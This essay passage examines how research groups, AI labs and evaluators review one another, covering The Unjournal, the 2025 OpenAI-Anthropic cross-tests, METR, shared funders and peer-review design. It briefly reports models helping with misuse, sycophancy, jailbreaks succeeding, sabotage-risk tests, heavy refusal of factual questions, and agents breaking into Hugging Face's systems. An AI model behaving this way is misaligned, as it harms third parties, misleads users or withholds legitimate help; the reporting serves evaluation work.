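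This exchange is the closest effective altruism has come to two groups reviewing each other, and it led both to change their figures. But each chose which piece of the other's work to examine, and neither looked at the other's management or how it chose its projects. They also argued in public, which let other people check the reasoning but made it more embarrassing to concede.

### The Unjournal

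The Unjournal, founded by the economist David Reinstein, tries to make this kind of criticism routine. It selects research that is already public, mostly in economics and related fields, and pays experts to evaluate it. The experts, who can sign their names or stay anonymous, write a report and rate the work on several scales, giving a range for each rating to show how sure they are. The authors can reply, and The Unjournal then publishes the reports, ratings and any reply. It does not accept or reject papers, so authors have no decision to lobby for.

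In one recent case it commissioned a review of a report by Rethink Priorities, a research group in the movement, which had itself reviewed GiveWell's discount rate. That rate determines how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) summarises three evaluations of the report. The evaluators generally approved of the report's coverage of the literature. They agreed with GiveWell that a person's welfare does not matter less merely because it comes later, but disagreed with parts of the report's treatment of health benefits.

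*Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026), which is anonymous, criticises the report as too long and its question as too fine-grained. The report compared rates of 4.0% and 4.3%, but the right rates for different regions probably differ by at least 0.3 percentage points. A benefit ten years away counts for 68% of its full value at 4.0% and 66% at 4.3%. GiveWell could change its rankings more by correcting almost any of its larger guesses. A specialist from a neighbouring group might have been too focused on the details to make this criticism.

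The Unjournal has also proposed covering research groups that receive sizeable grants, which would let donors see independent opinions of what a large grant had produced. The Happier Lives Institute's experience shows the limits of such reviews. Giving What We Can cited The Unjournal's positive review of the Institute's work on psychotherapy as a point in its favour, but still declined to rely on the Institute, partly because it wanted clearer rules for choosing which charities to recommend. Evaluators who read one report at a time would not have noticed that the Institute's assumptions differed between reports.

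### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published their results on the same day in late August. The two companies compete for customers, staff and investors, so neither had an obvious reason to flatter the other.

Each company tested models that the other had already released, through the ordinary developer interface. Both relaxed some of their models' usual safeguards so that safety filters would not interfere with the tests. They did not share training data, unreleased models or internal records.

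Anthropic studied how OpenAI's models behaved in invented situations, such as when a user asked for help with something harmful or when a model had a chance to undermine human oversight. It found that o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. Nearly all the models from both companies sometimes agreed too readily with a user's mistaken beliefs.

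OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a developer's rules when a user tried to override them. It also found that some tricks for getting round restrictions worked better on Claude than on OpenAI's reasoning models. In one test of factual questions, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, so it made few false statements. OpenAI's models answered far more often and made more mistakes. Both companies published some results that favoured the other.

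Collusion, a worry among American accountants about reciprocal reviews, was less of a danger here because anyone with access to the released models could run similar tests and expose a whitewash. Fairness was a bigger problem. Anthropic had developed its tests while working on its own models and knew less about how to get the best performance from OpenAI's, so it warned against reading the results as an exact comparison. Cooperation between rivals is also fragile. Earlier in August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, although Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

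Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic learned much about the other as an organisation. A test can show that a model helps with a dangerous request, but not whether the company's staff already knew, whether anyone tried to delay the release, or whether managers listened. These things matter more in the long run because they also affect the company's next model. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released a newer version of Claude, so some of the findings were already about older models. An organisational review would have required each company to let the other interview its staff and read its internal safety decisions, which competitors are unlikely to agree to without an intermediary they both trust.

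### METR's reviews of AI companies

The nonprofit METR sometimes reviews AI companies. It sees more than a competitor would, but the companies do not review it in return.

The terms of these reviews have varied. When METR assessed the dangers of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. In exchange, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could allow for it, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

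METR had more freedom to disagree in public when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was very low, but criticised some of the supporting arguments and evidence. That same year it advised OpenAI on how to test whether criminals could retrain a freely downloadable model to do harm. OpenAI published a list of which recommendations from outside experts it had adopted and which it had declined. Few of the charities reviewed by Giving What We Can and others have responded so precisely.

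In 2026, as well as examining plans and predictions, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. METR published its own account of what the agents did and why. Such an investigation depends on records of the agents' actions and reasoning, most of which outsiders never see.

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. This removes one reason to be lenient, but METR still depends on the companies' cooperation. A company that dislikes a review can offer less access next time, and METR has no equivalent of INPO's threat to suspend a nuclear operator. Its position would be stronger if companies agreed to the terms of access and publication before either side knew the findings.

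## Can groups with shared funders and beliefs judge one another fairly?

AI safety groups depend on a few large funders, hire from one another, and mostly agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A donor may therefore wonder how far to trust their praise of one another. That praise can be circular, meaning that it rests on other groups' praise or on shared assumptions. This can happen in four ways, each of which needs a different remedy. The people who know a group's work well tend to be those who like its cause. Reviewers may share the group's mistaken beliefs. Two groups may go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment. And a reviewer who sees a serious fault may keep quiet for fear of losing a grant or a job.

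### Who knows the work well enough to judge it?

A commenter replying to Wiblin in 2016 worried that most people who knew MIRI's work would be sympathetic to it, because anyone who thought its subject was as remote as overpopulation on Mars would not be following the field.

This effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists hear a short description of a group's ideas. A hundred find the ideas promising, and half of those go on to read the group's papers. Of the other 900, only 2% (18 people) do. Of the 68 people who now know the work, 50 (74%) liked the ideas from the start, compared with 10% of the original thousand. A survey of well-informed people would find strong support even if reading the papers had changed nobody's mind.

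Well-informed people who favour an idea may still be right, since some came to like it by studying it, and those who stopped reading know very little about it. A convenor can look beyond supporters by asking people who studied the work for other reasons. The commenter suggested academics who had remarked on one of MIRI's papers, and people who had attended a MIRI workshop but not gone on to work there. Paying specialists with no previous interest is better still, and Open Philanthropy did this for its 2016 review. Hostile reviewers are a poor choice because, as another commenter pointed out, an overseer who thought the cause foolish would be tempted to discredit it by making MIRI look bad.

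Witnesses also choose whether to speak to a review panel, so those who do may not be representative. Airbnb guests review 69% of their hosts. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) describes an experiment in which Airbnb took guests who had gone many days without writing a review and offered half of them a $25 coupon to write one. The offer raised the review rate by 70% and lowered the rate of five-star reviews by eight percentage points, so the guests who had stayed silent were less satisfied than those who wrote unprompted. Former staff of a research group might differ in either direction, since a grievance can also make people keen to talk. A panel should therefore follow up with people who don't answer its first email, and perhaps pay them for their time.

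### Beliefs that reviewers share

Ben Hoffman's *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (2017) begins with a three-year-old who could earn stickers for good behaviour, but one morning covered the whole chart herself. Hoffman thought the movement was doing something similar. GiveWell measured its success by visits to its website and the money people gave on its advice. These figures measure how far people trusted GiveWell rather than how many lives the money saved. GiveWell had once estimated that VillageReach, a charity working on immunisation in Mozambique, could save a life for $1,000. It later doubted this estimate, but still counted the money it had directed there as part of its impact. In 2013 it stopped arranging formal outside reviews, partly because of their cost.

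Hoffman argued that the movement then used this trust to win support for work that was harder to check. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, and its main donor relied largely on Open Philanthropy's own assessment of its performance. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, mainly for the influence that came with a board seat for Karnofsky. His housemate and future brother-in-law was a leading researcher at OpenAI. In the same year the Centre for Effective Altruism launched four funds for donors who wanted an expert to choose for them. All the fund managers worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. One of them, Nick Beckstead, was a trustee of the Centre and ran a fund that could give it money.

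Hoffman compared all this to a confidence game, but conceded that insiders might know things that are hard to explain to outsiders. The comparison seems too strong for GiveWell, because its estimates drew on randomised trials and so did not depend only on people's faith in GiveWell. AI safety has no such trials, so the criticism applies more strongly there. If a reviewer thinks well of a group because a large funder supports it, and the funder supports it partly because that reviewer speaks well of it, a donor who hears from both learns very little. Reviewers can reduce this problem by stating which judgements come from their own examination and which from the group's reputation.

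*Doing EA Better* (2023), an essay by about ten anonymous members of the effective altruism movement, called the movement too homogeneous, hierarchical and insular. It argued that the "value-aligned" people whom organisations liked to hire and fund were those who accepted a whole set of beliefs, including utilitarian ethics and a particular way of thinking about catastrophic risks. Colleagues who share so many beliefs can work together quickly, but they may all overlook the same mistake.

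Grantmakers may have similar backgrounds too. The head of an AI policy group looked up the careers of the people making AI safety grants at five large funders and found almost nobody who had made grants outside the movement. This critic was frustrated at never learning how donors had judged the group. But if the finding is right, a funder's opinion is a weaker check on the reviewers than it appears.

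Reviewers' shared assumptions can also bias them against the group under review. In 2017 a critic noticed that all four technical advisers on Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to AI safety based on it, which made them sympathetic to MIRI's intellectual rivals. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted advisers who were likely to be critical of the OpenAI grant, and two of the four MIRI advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI. If all four overrated machine learning, they would have judged MIRI too harshly and OpenAI too leniently, and their agreement would not have exposed the mistake.

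Someone replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out with MIRI's approach and moved towards machine learning. The critic named eight other people who knew the work. Three of them had since joined MIRI, and a fourth, Kosoy, had written one of the papers under review. Adding them to the panel would have balanced the advisers' views, but it would also have brought back the selection problem.

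### How much does another reviewer add?

The damage done by a shared belief depends on how closely the reviewers' errors are related. Suppose *n* reviewers each give a group a score. Each score has an error with variance *s*² (the average squared error), and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average score is

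*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below *s*²*r*. Dividing *s*² by the variance of the average gives the number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally accurate.

| Correlation between errors | 3 reviewers are worth | 6 are worth | 12 are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5 |
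| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If insiders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, doubling the panel from six to twelve insiders would gain almost nothing. Adding two outsiders who know less about the field would help more, even if their errors had three times the variance, provided those errors were unrelated to anyone else's. If the panel weights opinions by their precision (one divided by the variance), the six insiders have a combined precision of 1.71 and each outsider adds 0.33, for a total of about 2.4. No number of extra insiders could achieve this. A plain average of all eight scores is almost as accurate, so the panel doesn't need to calculate the weights.

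This answers much of the objection that outsiders lack the knowledge to judge. Even one outsider whose errors had 7.5 times the variance of an insider's would add as much as six more insiders, provided the panel gave that opinion a suitably small weight. But the outsiders' errors have to be independent. If two academics learned from the same colleagues to dismiss AI risk, and their errors also have a correlation of 0.5, the total falls from 2.4 to about 2.2. Choosing outsiders from different fields is safer.

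Nobody knows how strongly the errors of AI safety groups are correlated. Agreement between reviewers does not show this, since reviewers may agree because they are all correct.

Averaging also cannot remove a bias that all the reviewers share. If six insiders rate every AI safety group 10 points too high out of 100, their average will be 10 points too high, as would the average of sixty. Adding two unbiased outsiders, with 28% of the weight, would reduce the error only to about 7 points. The bias may not matter to a donor choosing between two AI safety groups, since it raises both scores, but it matters a great deal to a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets.

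Groups with the same funder do not always share beliefs, though. The quarrel over MIRI's advisers shows that AI safety has factions, and groups competing for a grant have good reason to look for one another's faults, as rival accounting firms did. A rival's errors will often be opposite to a friend's, so a panel with one of each may do better than a panel of two friends. The rival may exaggerate, so the panel should rely on the complaints it can check.

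### Trading favours

Reviewers can share a mistaken belief in good faith, whereas groups that trade favours have some idea that they are doing so, even if they never discuss it.

Suppose groups A and B review each other every year. A report that overlooks faults is worth 10 units to the group under review, because it pleases donors. It leaves the group that writes it 2 units worse off, because that group dislikes misleading people and might get caught. If they exchange reports only once and submit them at the same time, each group does better to be honest, because it avoids the 2-unit loss and cannot change what the other has written.

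If the reviews are repeated each year, B may respond to an honest report from A by being honest about A from then on. A would then save 2 each year, starting now, but lose 10 each year, starting next year. Let *d* be the chance each year that the reviews continue for another year. A gains by flattering B as long as 10*d* is greater than 2, so even a 25% chance of another round is enough to keep the favours going.

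Avoiding reciprocal pairs makes favours harder to sustain but does not rule them out. In a ring of six, A reviews B but F reviews A, so B cannot return A's favour directly. If A stops flattering B, B no longer gets anything for flattering C and may stop the following year. C then stops flattering D, and so on until F stops flattering A in the fifth year. A therefore gains from flattery only if 10*d*⁵ is greater than 2, which requires *d* to be above about 72%. If the same six directors are 90% likely to continue each year, A still gains, because 10 × 0.9⁵ is 5.9.

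The ring loses its advantage if every group can read every report, because F would see that A had been honest about B and could punish A the next year. Private reports therefore make favour-trading harder, but they also prevent donors from noticing it. Changing who reviews whom between rounds also helps, because a group cannot count on having the same reviewer next time to return a favour.

### When astronomers rank their rivals

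Astronomers have tried reviews by competitors on a far larger scale. Applicants typically ask for five to ten times as many nights as a leading telescope has, and a committee chooses between them. Michael Merrifield once had three weeks to assess 113 applications, which at 20 minutes each took a full working week on top of his job. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, proposed that each applicant should rank a few rivals' applications instead. Anyone who didn't would be disqualified. Applicants whose rankings came close to the combined ranking would move up a few places, which was meant to discourage carelessness and sabotage.

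Merrifield and Saari simulated a competition in which 100 applicants refereed one another's proposals. When each ranked eight proposals, the errors in the combined list were about as large as the uncertainty in a single referee's judgement. They then made 10% of the referees rank at random and 5% deliberately reverse the true order. Scoring referees by their agreement with the combined list separated these two groups from the competent referees fairly well. But most referees in the simulation were honest and competent, and their errors were unrelated. If most had made the same mistake, the few who had not would have received lower scores.

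They also asked referees to predict how the community would rank the proposals rather than give their own preferences. *PeerNomination* (2020) compares the result to a Keynesian beauty contest, the economist John Maynard Keynes's example of a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. This is a bad incentive for groups that may share an error, because a reviewer who has noticed the error would lose by reporting it.

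Several organisations have tried having applicants review one another's proposals. The US National Science Foundation ran a pilot with 131 applications in 2013 but never published a report on it. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) describes a trial in which the applicants' ranking correlated somewhat with the regular committee's grades. Applicants and committee seemed to agree about the weakest proposals, but the applicants whose proposals the committee liked most had not taken part.

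*Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) reports a more informative trial at the European Southern Observatory, in which 172 applicants volunteered to review one another's proposals. When one set of three reviewers placed a proposal in the top quarter, a separate set of three agreed about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The experts on the regular committee agreed equally often before they met to discuss the proposals. But the trial had no effect on who got telescope time, so nobody had anything to gain by marking down a rival.

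ALMA, a large array of radio telescopes in Chile, has used the method to award observing time. In 2021, over 1,000 reviewers assessed 1,497 proposals, according to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022). ALMA was the first observatory to award most of its time this way. Each reviewer ranked ten proposals without knowing who had written them. ALMA replaced any proposal on which the reviewer had a conflict of interest, and cancelled the reviewer's own proposal if they did not submit their reviews. Reviewers delivered 1,492 of the 1,497 sets of reviews on time, and ALMA cancelled only one proposal. Applicants found 73% of the comments helpful and rated students' comments about as highly as senior researchers', though many were concerned about how widely the rankings of their proposals varied.

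ALMA did not give a bonus for agreement. Donovan Meyer and colleagues point out that such a bonus could penalise honest differences of opinion, but that without one, anonymous reviewers have no particular incentive to do a good job.

These results suggest that competitors can review one another competently, but they are weaker evidence on whether a few groups that know one another would resist the temptation to mark rivals down. An ALMA reviewer sees fewer than 1% of the rival proposals, so ranking a strong one low hardly improves the reviewer's own chances. In a ring of six groups where each sits on two panels, each group reviews 40% of its rivals, and the groups can't be made anonymous.

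### Making a report irrelevant to its writer's chances

A funder might want to use mutual reviews to decide which groups get money. In *Impartial Peer Review*, Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues (2015) warn that under Merrifield and Saari's scheme, applicants can often help themselves by giving strong rivals low marks, even if they lose part of the bonus. They wanted an impartial rule, under which applicants' reviews of others cannot affect their own chance of winning.

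Alon, Fischer and colleagues proved in *Sum of Us* (2009) that an impartial rule cannot guarantee a sensible choice unless it involves some chance. The simplest case has two groups and one grant. A and B endorse each other, and the rule gives the grant to A. B then withdraws its endorsement of A. Under an impartial rule, this cannot change B's own result, so A must still win. But A now has no endorsements and B has one, so the funder has chosen the only group that nobody supports. Alon and colleagues showed that the same problem arises with any number of groups and any number of grants, unless every group gets one.

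One solution is to divide the groups at random into two sets and judge each set using only the other set's reports. A group's reports then affect only groups it is not competing with. On average, the winners have at least a quarter of the support that the best possible choice would have. More elaborate versions get close to the best choice when there are many winners, but they work less well when there are few groups. If a funder divides six groups into two sets of three and picks one from each, there is a 40% chance that the best two are in the same set, in which case one of them will lose.

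Kurokawa and colleagues designed a different rule for large competitions. The funder lists the *k* applicants with the highest ratings, then adds anyone who could have got onto the list by giving zero to every proposal they reviewed. If each applicant reviews *m* proposals, this adds at most *m* applicants. The funder then draws lots, giving each applicant in the pool a *k*/(*k* + *m*) chance of winning. On average, the winners' total rating is at least that fraction of the total for the top *k* applicants under honest reviews. At one large AI conference, which accepted 413 papers and gave each reviewer fewer than ten, the fraction would be at least 97%. With two grants and three reviews per group, it would be 40%.

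Collusion is harder to prevent than misreporting by a single group. Alon and colleagues proved that a selection rule that also prevents coalitions from gaining by misreporting can hardly do better than a lottery. With two grants and six groups, a lottery achieves on average a third of the highest possible support, and no rule that prevents such gains can guarantee more than 40%.

These rules also assume that each group cares only about winning. They give a director no reason to be fair to a friend or an enemy, or to spend time on a careful report. In a small field, the funder would do better not to use mutual rankings. If groups A and B want the same grant, the funder can leave A's report on B out of that decision.

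### Showing both sides their reviews at once

If A can read B's report before finishing its own, it can reward or punish B immediately. Airbnb tested a way to prevent this. For one group of users, it hid the host's and guest's reviews until both had been written or a deadline had passed. Users in the other group could see each other's reviews as soon as they were written.

Holtz and Fradkin report that hiding the reviews made guests 12% more likely, and hosts 17% more likely, to write something negative. Yet guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, because they had fewer chances to retaliate against a host who had criticised them. The guests' average rating fell by just 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star on a five-star scale. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) found that users retaliated less against criticism and returned kindness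 less often. However, the more honest reviews did not reduce adverse selection, which arises when users cannot recognise bad hosts and guests in advance.

The six groups in the earlier example would get the same protection from submitting their drafts at the same time, but it would be limited. Unlike an Airbnb guest and host, who may never meet again, the directors of two AI safety groups may deal with each other for years and can retaliate in the next round.

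Publishing the reports can also make them kinder. On Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, public ratings rose steadily from 2005 to 2014, when 81% were between 4.75 and 5 stars. Private feedback did not rise in the same way. Holtz and Fradkin explain that people feel bad about giving a rating that might keep someone from getting work.

### Fear of funders and future employers

A reviewer who has no arrangement with the reviewed group may still leave out the worst findings. *Doing EA Better* was published anonymously by a group calling itself ConcernedEAs, whose members said they feared for their careers, their funding and their place in the community. Open Philanthropy and, until its collapse, FTX had paid for much of the work on catastrophic risks. Funders and leading researchers also knew one another socially, so a critic who annoyed one funder might lose the goodwill of them all.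 The writers accepted that prominent funders were sincere in saying they welcomed disagreement, but expected to stay anonymous until they saw hard-to-fake evidence that fundamental criticism would not harm the people who made it.

One essay argued that the effective altruism movement welcomed small technical corrections but resisted criticism of its basic assumptions or prominent figures. In a discussion headed *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a reader asked for one good example of fundamental criticism that the movement had wrongly neglected. Someone cited an entry to a criticism contest, which the essay had already mentioned. The entry, which won no prize, warned about conflicts of interest and discussed money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Another reply suggested that the entry would have had more influence if it had been more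 concrete.

One good warning that won no prize is weak evidence of suppression. The essay's other evidence was mostly indirect, such as the kinds of projects that got funded and reports of superiors discouraging critics. Fear is hard to measure because people who stay silent leave no record, but it can affect what reviewers write even if it is mistaken. When Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, it acknowledged that an organisation that gets most of its money from one funder may become accountable mainly to that funder.

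Reviewers also have a reason to please the group they review if it chooses and pays them. Citing the consulting fees that Arthur Andersen earned from Enron, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggested that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. Assessors would rotate between companies and could report interference through a protected channel.

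Six research groups could do the same by paying the convenor, who would pay the reviewers. This would stop a group from rewarding a lenient reviewer with more work, but it would not help a reviewer who is afraid of the funder that supports all six groups.

Anonymous testimony protects people from that funder more directly, but a single anonymous complaint is weak evidence of bad management. Suppose two groups each have 20 former employees, and each person has a 5% chance of having a serious complaint if their group was well managed and a 40% chance if it was badly managed. If the convenor invites complaints, there is a 64% chance that at least one person has one to make about the well-managed group, and someone almost certainly has one about the other. If the convenor instead asks all 20 people from each group in confidence and they answer frankly, the well-managed group will usually have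 no more than two complaints and the badly managed one about eight.

The convenor should know who the witnesses are, even if the panel and the group do not. The convenor can then confirm where they worked, ask for documents, and find out whether two witnesses saw the same event or only heard the same rumour. But the more detail the panel gives the group to respond to, the more easily the group can guess who spoke.

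### What each remedy leaves unsolved

| Remedy | Problem it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Paying specialists to study the work, and chasing silent witnesses | Supporters are more likely to know the work and to speak up | The convenor's own choice of whom to ask |
| Outside members from different fields | Shared assumptions, and fear of funders if the outsiders don't need their money | Limited knowledge, and any bias the outsiders have too |
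| No reciprocal pairs | Direct exchange of favours | Favours passed round the ring |
| Handing in reports together | Reward and revenge within a round | Reward and revenge in the next round |
| Pooled payment | The reviewer's wish for more work from the reviewed group | Dependence on a common funder |
| Anonymous testimony | Fear of reprisal | Accusations that are hard to check or answer, and witnesses' shared beliefs |

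A small scheme should probably start with outside reviewers, because the other changes make reviewers freer to say what they think but do little to correct a mistake they all share.

A friendly panel can still be useful if readers allow for its friendliness. Suppose a panel praises 95% of good groups and 70% of poor ones, and criticises the rest. A donor who starts out thinking a group is equally likely to be good or poor should put the chance that it is good at only 58% after reading praise, but at 14% after reading criticism.

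## What does a review cost, and when is it worth the cost?

A review with outside specialists, a convenor and confidential interviews takes weeks of skilled work. Much of that work never appears on an invoice, because the reviewed group's staff do it during their normal hours or reviewers do it as a favour.

### Hours and money

Wiblin expected the proposed survey about MIRI to take 100 to 300 hours, including respondents' time, and put the cost at under 1% of MIRI's budget of around $2 million a year. That is less than $20,000, or at most about $67 an hour if the survey took 300 hours. $20,000 would have been about 2% of the $948,000 that MIRI spent in 2014.

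Giving What We Can spent about 10 researcher-days (80 hours) on each evaluator in 2023 and about 20 researcher-days on each in its 2025 round. Planning and correspondence took up much of that time, and neither figure includes the hours the evaluators spent answering questions.

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI was much bigger. Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, seven people met for a day, and advisers and academics wrote about 17 technical reviews. *Inside The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2025) reports that people paid to evaluate research take 9.6 hours on average. If each technical review took that long, the total comes to about 320 hours, excluding the inquiries into MIRI's management and all of MIRI's own time. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had put in several times as much effort as charities usually do when GiveWell pays them a "participation grant" for taking part in a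 review. It did not say how much of its $500,000 grant was for MIRI's time.

One of the panels in the earlier example with six groups might need roughly the following hours.

| Who | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers | Reading, agreeing the cruxes, visiting, interviewing and writing | 180 |
| Reviewed group | Self-assessment, interviews, checking the draft and replying | 80 |
| Convenor | Choosing reviewers, handling confidential material and following up | 40 |
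| Total | | 300 |

At $67 an hour, this comes to $20,000. At $150 an hour, based on Omega's generous figure of $300,000 a year for a researcher, it comes to $45,000. Each group in the ring also supplies two reviewers to other panels, which takes about 200 hours per round. That is 1% of annual working hours for a staff of ten and over 3% for a staff of three.

National reviews put most of the work on the reviewed institutions too. In the UK's Research Excellence Framework, expert panels grade universities' research every few years, and public funding bodies use the grades to allocate funding. UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published* gives the cost of the 2021 round as £471 million. The funding bodies spent £17 million, and the panel members' time was worth £24 million. Universities spent the other £430 million preparing their submissions. Times Higher Education put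 the cost at about £6,000 per researcher submitted.

The total was still 3–4% of the money that depended on the results, compared with about 12% for grants that researchers apply for project by project. By this standard, a $20,000 review looks cheap for a group that spends $2 million a year. But a convenor who budgeted only for reviewers and administration would miss about nine-tenths of the cost, on the British figures. With billions of pounds at stake, universities had good reason to polish their submissions. A group has less reason to do this for a private review, and the convenor can also limit the work by accepting existing plans and budgets. UKRI hoped to save nearly £100 million next time, partly by taking data from records that universities already kept.

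### What the hours leave out

Wiblin suspected that MIRI's skilled staff were worth more than MIRI paid them. If their time is worth three times what they are paid, and the same is true of the reviewers, a $20,000 review really costs $60,000. The director's time is especially hard to replace. Soares found that explaining MIRI's priorities took a lot of time, even with someone as well informed as Dewey, and he planned not to agree to another long review until that one was over. A demanding review can therefore delay others that might have been more useful.

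Even a short review can take a lot of organising. *External evaluation of GiveWell's research* (Gertler, 2020) reposts GiveWell's 2013 explanation of why it had stopped arranging formal outside reviews. In 2011 the development economist Tobias Pfutze had spent ten hours choosing a charity, using GiveWell's research and anything else he found useful. In return, GiveWell donated to the charity he chose, which gave him no reason to flatter GiveWell. GiveWell was pleased with this arrangement, but designing the task, finding someone qualified and willing, and supporting him took much more effort than the ten hours suggest. Many accomplished development economists had very little time, and those most interested in practical aid were more likely to have ties to a particular charity or programme.

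A leak could cost more than the review. A reviewer may see research that the group thinks would be dangerous to publish, or learn why somebody lost their job. If there is a 1% chance of a leak that does $500,000 of damage, the expected cost is $5,000. The group can keep its most sensitive work from outside specialists, as MIRI did with logical induction in 2016, but then fewer people check it.

Public reviews can also give hostile readers details to take out of context. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, used to publish scores from internal and outside evaluators under its articles. Ozzie Gooen, who helped set this up, did not know why it ended, but in a comment on Gertler's post he mentioned this problem and the reviewers' time. He also recalled that the evaluators disagreed a lot at first but converged within weeks. They may have become better judges, or just learned what scores the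 others gave.

Reviews can also push a group towards conventional work. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied more than 100,000 cycles of the NIH's R01 research grants from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far a project departed from the scientist's earlier work and how much it stood out from others in the field. On all four measures, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the difference was larger for new investigators. A risky project is more likely to have failed by the time it comes up for renewal, so some of these refusals may have been sensible.

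A private panel with no money to give should put less pressure on a group, but the director may still choose projects that will look good at the next review. Suppose a group drops a project that has a 5% chance of a result worth $10 million and replaces it with a safe one worth $300,000. Next year's panel will probably praise the group for finishing on time, but the group has given up $200,000 in expected value, ten times the price of the review.

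Lastly, the panel may be wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that their conference's decisions would become more arbitrary if it accepted fewer papers, and advised authors not to be too discouraged by rejection. A director whose panel picks one project in twelve for closure should be cautious for the same reason.

### When does a review pay for itself?

Suppose a group spends $2 million a year, and a $20,000 review has a 10% chance of prompting a change that makes one year's spending 20% more valuable. That change would be worth $400,000 (20% of $2 million), so the review's expected gain is $40,000 (10% of $400,000), twice its cost. The review would break even at a 5% chance.

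If the panel's advice also has a 3% chance of leading to an equally large change for the worse, the expected gain falls to (0.10 − 0.03) × $400,000 = $28,000. The chance of a good change then has to be at least 8% for the review to be worth its cost.

| | Value of a good change | Expected gain | Gain minus cost | Chance of a good change needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million group | $400,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | 5% |
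| The same, with a 3% chance of harm | $400,000 | $28,000 | $8,000 | 8% |
| $300,000 group | $60,000 | $6,000 | −$14,000 | 33% |
| The same, with a 3% chance of harm | $60,000 | $4,200 | −$15,800 | 36% |
| $2 million group where nobody would act | $400,000 | $0 | −$20,000 | Cannot break even |

The smaller group shouldn't buy this review unless it has strong reason to think something is wrong. It could justify spending up to $4,200, or about 63 hours at $67 an hour, if a review that short were as likely to find the problem as this one.

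The 10% is the chance that the panel finds something important that the group doesn't already know, multiplied by the chance that somebody then acts on it, for example 25% times 40%. If the director acts on only one such finding in ten, the 10% drops to 2.5%, and the expected gain, now $10,000, no longer covers the cost. Before the review starts, the convenor should ask the director and any funder who will read the report what they would do if it were unfavourable. If neither can think of a decision that might change, the convenor should cancel the review.

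The gain also depends on how long the benefit lasts. Compared with a benefit that lasts one year, the gain is half as large if the group would have found the problem itself six months later, and three times as large if the improvement lasts three years and the group would never have made it otherwise.

A funder can sometimes gain more from a review than a director can, because it can redirect a whole grant. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $1 million less in the first year than it had considered. The 320 hours it spent on the review would have cost $48,000 at $150 an hour. Leaving aside MIRI's time, the review was worth that cost if the $1 million did about 5% more good elsewhere than it would have at MIRI. If the reviewers were too harsh and the money would have done more good at MIRI, the review made things worse.

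### What one review changed

All these percentages are guesses, and nobody has measured how often a review improves an AI safety group. GiveWell has published an unusually detailed estimate of how a critical review affected its decisions.

In 2023 GiveWell tried "red teaming", or deliberately looking for ways it could be wrong. According to GiveWell's *November 2024 Updates* (2024), a team of its researchers and outside experts spent two weeks on each of its four top charities. They found four mistakes and ten other issues to work on. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that in 2024 this led GiveWell to make about $37 million of grants it would not otherwise have made, and not to make about $20 million of grants it otherwise would have. GiveWell made about $340 million of grants in total that year.

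Most of the effect came from comparing several sources on how many people die of a disease, where GiveWell had usually relied on one. This simple check, which someone who knew little about malaria could have suggested, accounted for about $34 million of the new grants and $14 million of the prevented ones. In Chad, for example, GiveWell decided that its usual source had greatly underestimated malaria, and directed over $29 million to fighting it there.

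Other findings were just as valid but did not change any grants. For example, GiveWell had assumed that 5–10% of young children would have mosquito nets without its campaigns. It raised this to 25–30%, which made the campaigns look 20–25% less cost-effective.

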